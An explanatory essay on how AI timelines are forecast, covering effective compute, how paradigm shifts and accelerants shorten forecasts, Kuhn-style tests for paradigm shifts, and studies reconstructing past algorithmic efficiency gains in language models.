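# Paradigm Shifts and Accelerants in AI Timelines

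## How AI timelines are forecast, and three ways an innovation can shorten one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It usually takes the form of a probability distribution over dates, though people often quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental work. Definitions of AGI vary, so two people who name the same year may disagree about what will happen that year.

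Most AI timelines extend existing trends. For years, developers have trained AI systems with fast-growing amounts of computing power and steadily better methods, and forecasters estimate how long that growth would have to continue to reach their milestone. A paradigm shift or an accelerant could change that estimate. A paradigm shift is a change in the basic method of building AI systems, after which progress depends on different inputs or follows a different scaling curve. An accelerant is anything besides the next method itself that makes that method arrive sooner or take effect faster, such as a surge of investment or AI that helps with AI research. The effect of either on a timeline depends on how the ordinary forecast is calculated.

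### From training compute to effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Today's leading systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and do tasks. Their performance has improved fairly regularly as training compute has grown, a pattern known as a scaling law. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, estimates that training compute is growing more than 4x a year. Higher spending contributes a factor of about 2.5, faster chips a factor of 1.3, and chips better suited to AI another 1.3.

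The other half of the trend is algorithmic efficiency, or how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Forecasters express an improvement in efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new method's result. (Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls this a "compute efficiency gain".) To measure it, researchers plot ability against compute for the old method, train a model with the new method, and read off the plot how much compute the old method would need for the same score. If the new method achieves with 10^24 FLOP what the old one achieved with 10^25, the gain is 10x.

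Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains in efficiency. According to 80,000 Hours' figures, training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 12x a year.

The measure gives a single number for a gain only if the new method's curve runs parallel to the old one. If the new curve is steeper, the gain is scale-dependent, meaning the factor grows with the size of the training run. The factor can also change with the test used to define "the same result". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, builds its model on effective compute but calls the idea that one compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught". One problem is that developers can now improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each question, which uses compute that isn't counted in the training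 total.

### Years left on a trend

Once progress has a yardstick, the simplest forecast is a division:

years left = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, which is 1.18 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 15). If the milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, or six orders, the wait is 6 ÷ 1.18, or 5.1 years. These inputs are illustrative, but 80,000 Hours estimates a similar gap, about 300,000x or five and a half orders, between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2023.

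| Case | Orders to go | Orders per year | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 6 | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| A one-off gain of 10x | 5 | 1.18 | 4.25 |
| A trend half as fast again | 6 | 1.76 | 3.4 |
| The old method cannot reach the milestone | no finite number | 1.18 | never |

The efficiency figure is the weakest input to this calculation. The Epoch AI essay guesses that better software multiplies effective compute by about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If compute keeps growing 5x a year, the wait is 6.0 years at the low end of that interval and 2.5 years at the high end. That 3.5-year difference is larger than what either innovation in the table would save.

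### One-off gains, rate changes and removed limits

A one-off gain is a single step forward, after which the trend continues at its old speed. If the trend is 1.18 orders of magnitude per year, a tenfold gain takes one order off the gap and saves 1 ÷ 1.18 years, or about ten months, whether the milestone is three orders away or thirty. Even an impressive efficiency breakthrough can therefore leave a timeline nearly unchanged, because progress on the trend already amounts to a tenfold gain about every ten months.

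A rate change saves more time when the gap is larger. If the trend runs 50% faster, the wait shrinks by a third, which saves 1.7 years on a gap of six orders of magnitude and 3.4 years on a gap of twelve. This rate change and the tenfold step save equal time when the gap is three orders, so steps matter more to someone who thinks AGI is close, and rate changes matter more to someone who thinks it is far off. A 50% speedup would also be hard to achieve. Effective compute would have to grow 58x a year instead of 15x, and if hardware supplies no more than its usual 5x, efficiency would have to improve nearly 12x a year instead of 3x.

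A scale-dependent gain falls between the two. It comes from a single discovery, but its value increases with training compute, so it acts as a rate change only while compute keeps growing.

The old method might not reach some abilities at any scale. If its curve flattens out below the milestone, no finite amount of scaling closes the gap, and the division gives "never". 80,000 Hours describes one possible limit of this kind. Current models do not keep learning on the job, and they need far more examples than people do. Some critics, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, have argued that most jobs will stay out of reach until a bigger breakthrough fixes this. A method that did so would count as a removed limit, because it would change the forecast from "never" to a finite wait.

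The length of that wait depends on when someone finds the method and how much of the old build-up it can use. Suppose the new method also needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than exists today, and everything accumulated in the meantime carries over. A discovery in year three would not change the milestone's date, because the compute will not exist until year 5.1. A discovery in year eight would bring the milestone that year, or as soon afterward as someone could train a full-sized model. If nothing carried over, the same discovery would not bring it until year thirteen. Existing resources that a new method could use immediately are called an overhang. When the overhang is large, the milestone's date depends more on when the method is discovered than on the trend.

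Forecasters seldom treat such a barrier as certain. Someone who gives it a 30% chance has, in effect, put 30% of their probability on very late dates or on never, and on learning that the barrier has been overcome, they move that 30% to earlier dates at once. The median may shift only modestly, even though the probability of very late dates drops sharply.

All three calculations risk double counting, because the measured trend already includes past innovations. According to 80,000 Hours, a new driver of progress has appeared every one or two years, often just as an older one was weakening, and this has kept the trend lines "weirdly steady". A forecaster who extrapolates the trend has already assumed that researchers will keep finding new innovations. Ordinary innovations only keep progress on that trend, so an innovation must be larger or come earlier than usual to shorten the timeline further.

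The forecast date could well slip, because the formula treats the yearly gain as constant. 80,000 Hours expects limits on chip production to take effect after 2028, possibly cutting the growth of available compute to about 50% a year. If training compute in the example grew 5x a year for two years and 1.5x a year thereafter, with efficiency still growing 3x a year, the wait would lengthen from 5.1 years to 7.6. A tenfold step would then save a year and a half instead of ten months, because an innovation saves more time when the underlying trend is slower.

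### Where the gap comes from

The example assumed that the milestone was six orders of magnitude away. A real forecast has to estimate that distance, which requires a measure of ability that has changed steadily in the past.

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long human experts take to do the task. According to 80,000 Hours, the time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. It also reports that by September 2026 the leading models had time horizons above 16 hours at 50% success and near three hours at 80%.

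The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one score. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to this score. In August 2026, it put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year.

Neither measure has a known value at which the milestone is reached. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They concede that nobody knows what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one does, so they prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x at the time, that it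 would be 20x for an Automated Coder, and that uplift minus one would double every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. This is the same division as before, with doublings in place of orders of magnitude. It gives a date in the spring of 2028, and the group's two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates.

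Agreement among the methods is mildly reassuring, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade. He reports that the length of real internal work OpenAI's models could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, the trend is real, but progress on benchmarks overstates progress towards the milestone, so the gap is bigger than it looks.

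### How far apart the forecasts lie

In November 2026 forecasters had to account for an apparent rate change already under way. METR had sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores on the company's version of the capabilities index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9x the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. It says they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that they attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI itself. A 1.9x change would cut the worked example's 5.1 years to 2.7. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers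 found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

Forecasts of advanced AI published in October and November 2026 run from 2027 to decades away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) expects a Superhuman AI Researcher some time in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. The update also puts 35–65% on AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi uses the same definition of an AI researcher and puts 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". The October update from 80,000 Hours defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and considers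 it more likely than not by 2035. It gives about 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of more or less normal life, but says these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day. It also notes that even many sceptics now expect AGI within about 20 years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people in that community still thought the extreme risks were a few years away, and that many premises behind the alarm remained hotly contested.

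Individual forecasters have revised their estimates by almost as much as they differ from one another. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and the METR report was the biggest single reason. Lifland and colleagues now infer a 1.7x AI-driven speed-up from that report. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large.

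## What counts as a paradigm shift in AI

People use "paradigm shift" loosely, so a forecaster who expects one shift per decade and another who expects five may simply be counting different things. The phrase comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* described how sciences change.

### Kuhn's paradigms

Kuhn held that a mature science alternates between long stretches of "normal science" and occasional revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he sometimes used "paradigm" for everything a research community takes for granted, including its theories, instruments and values. He also used it more narrowly for an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that other scientists treat it as a model. During normal science, scientists work on puzzles that resemble the exemplar. They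 ignore or explain away results that don't fit, until enough troublesome ones pile up to shake their confidence and a rival approach takes over.

In a revolution of this kind, the new theory must solve nearly all the quantitative problems the old one could, but it may give up some explanations, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss. The standards for judging theories also change. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's account of gravity was poor because it had bodies acting on each other at a distance with no underlying mechanism. Coulomb's law of electrical attraction later had the same feature, but by then its resemblance to Newton's law counted in its favour. Kuhn called theories separated by such a revolution incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure.

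AI methods are rarely incommensurable in the strict sense. Two language models with quite different designs can predict the same text, and anyone can compare their errors. Strict incommensurability would make a compute-equivalent gain meaningless, because the measure compares how much compute two methods need to reach the same score.

The choice of test can still favour one side. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that each family of models becomes popular along with its own criteria for success. One of its examples is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for an annual recognition contest. ImageNet triggered a move to deep learning (neural networks with many layers). On the paper's account, it also led researchers to judge models in settings with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. The gains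 were real, but someone who needed a model to learn from fifty photographs would have measured progress differently.

### From science to technology

In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi applied Kuhn's idea to engineering in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, arguing that technologies develop in broadly the same way as sciences. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) restates the theory. A technological paradigm includes a body of partly tacit knowledge, a shared sense among engineers of how to improve things, and usually a basic model of the product. Aircraft engineers, for instance, improve the speed, range and take-off weight of a basic design, and the path of those improvements is a technological trajectory. Cimoli and Dosi expect a trajectory to hold its direction even when input prices change a good deal, and to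 break when the underlying knowledge changes radically.

AI's scaling trends fit this description fairly well. Researchers broadly agree on how to get the next improvement, and forecasters extrapolate the resulting trajectory. In Dosi's terms, a paradigm shift starts a new trajectory.

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), the management scholars Anderson and Tushman studied what happens after such a break in three industries: cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982). In their model, a breakthrough opens an "era of ferment" in which rival designs compete until one becomes the standard, and incremental improvement follows. They call the breakthrough a "discontinuity", whereas AI forecasters use that word for a jump in a measured trend. In these three industries, the original breakthrough design never became the standard, and most of the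 technical progress came during the ferment.

The Transformer, the neural-network design behind most LLMs, had a similar history. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 as a translation system, with one half that read a sentence and another that wrote the translation. Most LLMs keep only the writing half. A forecaster who judged a new paradigm by its first version would probably underestimate it. However, three industries, none of them much like AI research, are weak evidence for a general rule.

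Kuhn described scientific communities that are committed to a shared way of working and have their own measure of progress. That description also fits technology, but his idea that a crisis precedes a paradigm shift fits less well. In *Radical Innovation*, Utterback (1993) reviews research on established firms facing new technologies and reports that the old technology reached its peak only after the new one had threatened its survival. A new method could therefore start to displace LLMs while LLMs are still improving.

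### Three tests

The test closest to Kuhn is whether a change discards earlier methods and skills. As the Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* recounts, Tushman and Anderson proposed in 1986 that established firms respond differently to innovations that enhance their competences than to those that destroy them. The test has a weakness, because even a modest design change can make many existing skills obsolete. Utterback describes Henderson and Clark's study of firms that made alignment equipment for printing circuits onto semiconductors. The equipment went through five generations, each combining the components in a new way, and no firm that led one generation figured prominently in the next.

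Researchers may also experience an upheaval that has little to do with model design. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers. The interviewees recognised recurring cycles in their field but saw no historical parallel for recent changes in benchmark culture and software infrastructure.

Another test for a paradigm shift is whether the main input used to improve AI systems has changed. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces one such change to the late 1980s and 1990s. Until then, people had written the rules for expert systems by hand. Machine learning removed that bottleneck by letting a program work out the rules from examples, but people then had to curate the examples in a form the machine could use. Pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting ordinary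 text, later allowed developers to improve models using raw text and computing power, without anyone labelling the text. Reasoning models added reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success, and longer thinking time on each question. Forecasters need to identify the current input so they can track its supply.

The third test is whether the change alters the scaling curve or opens a new one. Researchers often describe a model's prediction error with a formula of this kind:

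error = floor + A ÷ C^α

C is training compute, the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants. A method that lowers A shifts the curve without making it steeper, while one that raises α gives a gain that grows with compute. Suppose two methods have the same floor and perform equally well at today's compute, but α is 0.05 for the old one and 0.06 for the new one. If the new method is given a thousand times today's compute, the old one would need about four times as much as that to match it. At a million times today's compute, the old one would need nearly 16 times as much. A method can also create a new curve by making ability rise with something other than training compute.

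### The tests applied to six changes

Deep learning passes all three tests. Before about 2012, people designed by hand the features that image-recognition systems detected, such as particular kinds of edges. Deep networks learned the features from labelled photographs, which made much of that work obsolete. Performance came to depend on labelled data and graphics chips, and accuracy kept rising as networks and datasets grew. Even this break was partial, because neural networks and their main training algorithm were decades old.

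The Transformer is harder to classify. It replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Researchers gave up much of their LSTM know-how but kept neural networks, the algorithm for training them, and "attention". This technique for weighing which other words matter had been used in translation systems since about 2014. The Transformer made far more compute usable because it processes all the words of a training passage in parallel, but it did not change the input by itself, since pretraining was what then took advantage of that compute.

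The best reason to call the Transformer a paradigm shift is its scaling curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares three systems at different scales: an LSTM, a Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and a modern Transformer. One reason to expect the Transformer's lead to widen with scale is that LSTMs make poor use of text from far back in a passage.

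The Chinchilla correction is named after a 2022 model by the AI company DeepMind. Until then, developers had followed a rule that ten times more compute called for a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much training data. DeepMind found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. For a thousandfold rise in compute, the old rule calls for about 6 times as much data and the new rule about 32 times, so the old rule's error grows with scale.

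*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* analyses this correction mathematically and finds that the gain depends on scale but doesn't change the exponent. The simple formula above can't represent that, because it treats compute as a single quantity, regardless of how developers divide it between model size and data. Chinchilla clearly passes the curve test, yet developers changed the ratio of model size to data while keeping the same architecture, the same inputs and practically all their skills.

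Training on human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, begins with people comparing a model's answers. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the LLM to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Human judgment was a new input, though developers needed little of it compared with the text used in pretraining. The method did not shift the pretraining curve. How big the change looks depends heavily on the measure. Human feedback did little for text prediction, but people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

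A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each word through only a few of them, so developers can enlarge the model without a proportional increase in compute. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and developers began applying it to large Transformers around 2020. The technique discards little and needs no new input. On the third test, it mostly shifts the existing curve, though whether the compute saving grows with scale is less settled.

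Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, show the opposite pattern to a Kuhnian revolution because developers keep almost everything from the earlier approach. They start with a pretrained LLM, give it problems with checkable answers and reward it for solving them. But they can now improve a model's abilities with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and scores rise along a new curve as reasoning time increases.

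| Change | Discards methods and skills? | New input? | Different or new curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, about 2012 | Yes, hand-designed features | Yes, labelled data and graphics chips | Yes |
| Transformer, 2017 | Partly, LSTM craft | Not by itself | Probably steeper |
| Chinchilla correction, 2022 | No | No, only new proportions | Yes, the gain grows with scale |
| Human feedback, 2022 | No | Partly, human judgments | No |
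| Mixture-of-experts | No | No | Mostly a shift of the old curve |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Almost nothing | Yes, reinforcement learning and thinking time | Yes, a new one |

Between 2012 and 2024, only one candidate passes all three tests for a paradigm shift, while five pass at least one test in part. Estimates of the arrival rate based on this history could therefore differ fivefold even if everyone agrees on the facts. The list of candidates is also debatable. By the input test, the big change in language models was pretraining, which became widespread in 2018, rather than the Transformer a year earlier.

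For forecasting, the inputs and the curve matter most, because they determine what to extrapolate. The loss of skills is more useful for judging how easily existing labs could adopt a new method. On that basis, deep learning, the Transformer and reasoning models count as paradigm shifts, but mixture-of-experts does not. Neither does Chinchilla, despite its effect on the curve, because the basic method stayed the same. Human feedback is borderline. A stricter reader of Kuhn could fairly object that a reasoning model is just an LLM with another stage of training.

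### How recent an ancestor AGI and LLMs share

A yes-or-no verdict hides how far a new method departs from the old one. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander replaces it with a question of degree: "how much of a new paradigm do we need?" He lists the landmarks on the way to current chatbots:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- multi-layer networks in 1967
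- modern deep learning in 2010
- the Transformer and the LLM in 2017
- human feedback and chatbots in 2022
- chains of thought and extra computing at answer time in 2024

Alexander treats this history as an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor but are only distantly related to most other systems descended from the multi-layer networks of 1967. Anyone who says AGI needs a new paradigm can then specify where that paradigm would branch off from the line that led to LLMs.

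Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning. He reads Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of LLMs, as believing that the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from LLMs. That view would put the common ancestor somewhere between 2010 and 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another critic of LLMs, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Alexander also uses the ages of the branches to estimate how long the next paradigm might take.

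The tree makes a vague disagreement more precise, but parts of the argument are weak. The brain shows that some kind of neural network can have general intelligence, but artificial networks are much simpler and learn differently, so the brain is only modest evidence about which design will reach it first. Technologies also merge, unlike the branches of a tree. Marcus's hybrid would come from two branches, as reasoning models already do. They combine LLMs with reinforcement learning, a separate line of research that earlier produced game-playing programs.

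The age of the common ancestor is also a rough guide to how much of today's investment a new method could use. A replacement for the Transformer that still learned by predicting text could use the same data and chips, and much of the same software. A deep-learning system that learned mainly by acting in the physical world could use the chips but would get far less from the text. A forecaster estimating the overhang therefore has to assess each resource separately.

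### New designs that leave no jump in the trend

A fundamentally new design need not produce a jump in performance. Cars were a new kind of transport, but early ones were only somewhat better than horses. Cooper and Schendel, whom Utterback quotes, describe how a new technology that threatens an industry typically starts out "crude and expensive" and spreads from one submarket to the next. If users switch when it becomes slightly better than the old technology, the best available performance doesn't jump.

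Suppose an old method scores 100 points on some test and gains 10 a year, while a new method starts at 60 and gains 25 a year. The new method catches up after two years and eight months, when both score about 127. From then on, the best score rises by 25 points a year instead of 10, but it never jumps. Now suppose that nobody tests the new method until year four. It then scores 160 against the old method's 140, and the chart shows a 20-point jump, equal to two years of progress with the old method. The new method improves at the same rate in both cases, and the jump appears only because nobody measured its early scores.

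A jump in performance does not always come with a new design. The two came together in the ImageNet contest, where the winning error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to about 16% in 2012, when a deep network won. By contrast, training models on human feedback made people prefer their outputs much more, with hardly any change in design. A smooth trend is therefore poor evidence that no paradigm shift has happened, and someone can expect a new paradigm without predicting a jump.

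Alexander makes a stronger claim about performance. He expects labs to avoid risky alternatives for as long as scaling LLMs works. If it stops working, he thinks they will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and progress will then resume from the same level at the same rate. The evolutionary tree describes only design, so it can't establish this. In the history Utterback reviews, new firms often pioneered the new technology while established ones put most of their money into the old. If a new method overtook LLMs this way while they were still improving, the trend could instead become steeper. But if LLMs stalled early, progress might pause while the new method caught up. In the example above, if the old method had stopped at 100 points, the best score would have stayed there for about nineteen months.

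Combining the old method with the new one could avoid that pause. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's essay on a possible brain-like paradigm, argues that developers might mix such a paradigm with LLMs, which would make takeoff slower and smoother. Reasoning models are a small precedent. Developers applied reinforcement learning to working LLMs, so the new method started from the level the old one had reached.

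## How much efficiency earlier shifts in language-model training brought

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction both changed the scaling curve, but forecasters also need to know by how much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better training methods between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Later work usually starts from this estimate. Progress should continue at a fairly steady pace if the gain came from many small improvements, but if a few rare discoveries account for most of it, the pace depends on when somebody makes the next one.

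### The smooth trend

Ho and colleagues collected about 230 language models for which they knew the size, the amount of training data and the score on standard tests of text prediction. They started from a scaling law with a separate term for each input:

error = floor + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the rest are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text count for a little more every year, each at a constant rate, and fitted the two rates to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates together determine how quickly the compute needed for a given score fell. It halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a fall of about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x.

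The 22,000x figure comes from compounding roughly that rate from 2014 to 2023, although later papers often give the period as 2012–2023. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even 10,000x. They also found that physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so even by their estimate, extra compute contributed more than better methods did.

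The model partly assumed a steady trend. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted the data almost as well. When the researchers let the pace change once, at the start of a chosen year, the difference was large for 2017, the year of the Transformer, and slight for the other years they tried. The model also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, one of the study's authors calls this assumption clearly false. He reports Parker Whitfill's argument that, after accounting for differences between labs, growth might be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

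Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer brought a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 46x. That equals about two years of progress at the average rate. On this view, the rest of the decade's progress came from a steady stream of other improvements.

### Testing the pieces one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for that stream. Hans Gundlach and colleagues released the paper in November 2025 and have since revised it. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers swap out one component of a model, retrain it and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same score.

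On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, no single component made a very large difference to training efficiency. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range gave the largest gain, 1.87x. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67x, and a newer way of marking each word's position in the passage gave 1.44x over the 2017 method. A newer activation function, which shapes how each artificial neuron responds, gave 1.17x. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.

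These gains shrank further when combined. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, predicts that a modern Transformer is 21.7x as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9x. For the changes since 2017 alone, the predicted gain was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the experiment would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

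Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the paper uses earlier estimates for them: 2x for mixture-of-experts, about 1.6x for better tokenizers (which split text into the units a model processes) and at most about 3x for better data. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 of the 22,000x unaccounted for.

### Gains that grow with compute

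Most of the missing factor may come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the earlier scaling formula to their models, the slope α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Six years of refinements hardly changed the Transformer's slope, but the LSTM's curve is much flatter than either Transformer's.

When two methods have the same floor, the formula implies that

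gain = constant × C^(α_new ÷ α_old − 1)

where C is the compute used to train the new model. With 0.089 and 0.067, the exponent on C is about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's lead by about 2.1.

The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew within the experiments themselves. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute to reach a fairly high level of error, which small models can reach, and 29x as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute in use in 2017, the gap is about 77x. The paper describes this as only slightly above earlier estimates and attributes one of 60x to Ho and colleagues, but they were quoting an older experiment on translation. Their own estimate was 7.2x, about a tenth of the 77x figure.

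The paper's formula gives a gain from the Chinchilla correction of about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and roughly 18x at 10^24. These figures assume that developers had been following the old rule, which is uncertain for many models. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of only 2x to 4x for the largest models of their time.

Putting the pieces together at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of notable models in 2023, gives the following reconstruction.

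| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 16% |
| All the other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The shares are on a log scale because the gains multiply. The total works out to about 2.1x a year over 2012–2023. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and the paper suggests the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, errors in the fitted exponents or many minor innovations.

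At 10^16 FLOP, a small amount of compute, the same innovations improved efficiency by perhaps 20x over the decade. That is less than the 32x that Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, would deliver in ten years.

### Progress relative to what?

When an efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, increasing the compute by 4.1x a year as the makers of notable models have done. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. It doesn't improve at all when measured against a dense Transformer (one without mixture-of-experts), because that advantage stays at 2x on the paper's figures.

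Steven Byrnes, whose essay on a brain-like paradigm came up earlier, thinks the 3x trend is mostly an artifact of the method. In his view, set out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), developers switched to the Transformer once, but the statistics kept showing new improvements from that switch for years afterwards.

A forecaster who estimates a timeline by dividing the remaining gap by yearly growth has to use the same reference model for both numbers. If they measure the gap in multiples of a current Transformer's compute but take efficiency growth from a trend that began with LSTMs, they count gains that no developer will get.

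### How solid the reconstruction is

The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM about 20 million, so estimating the gain at 2023 compute requires extending the fitted curves by at least four orders of magnitude. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain of 3,360x would range from 485x to 35,860x, assuming the curves still match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Without that assumption, the range is 17x to over two million. The paper reports that the Transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the total throughout these ranges, so the finding that progress was concentrated in a few changes is more certain than the estimate of its size.

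The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might have made the LSTM's curve steeper. But the experiments used short passages of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Ho and colleagues note that longer passages may favour the Transformer more. The first bias would overstate the Transformer's advantage and the second would understate it, and nobody knows which is larger.

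An earlier version of the paper seemed to explain the whole trend. That version extrapolated to 2025, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper. Its total of over 20,000x seemed to closely match 22,000x. The revision stops at 2023 compute, which partly explains its much lower total. Commentary that cites the older figures, including Epoch AI's essay, makes the reconstruction look more complete than it now is.

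Mixture-of-experts, counted among the small innovations, may have been a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. One estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above the 2x in the reconstruction. If they are even roughly right, there were three scale-dependent changes instead of two, and together they account for more than 88% of the total.

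### Better data

The two studies discussed so far provide little evidence about training data. Ho and colleagues could not separate the gains from better text from the gains from better use of the same text, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data.

An experiment from September 2026 measured the effects of better data and better model recipes separately. The researchers took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of them, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0x, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7x. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the pages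 that help a model most.

Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x gives 44x, but the newest recipe and newest data together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the period. The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains in the ablations, so this result is another reason to distrust any total reached by multiplying them.

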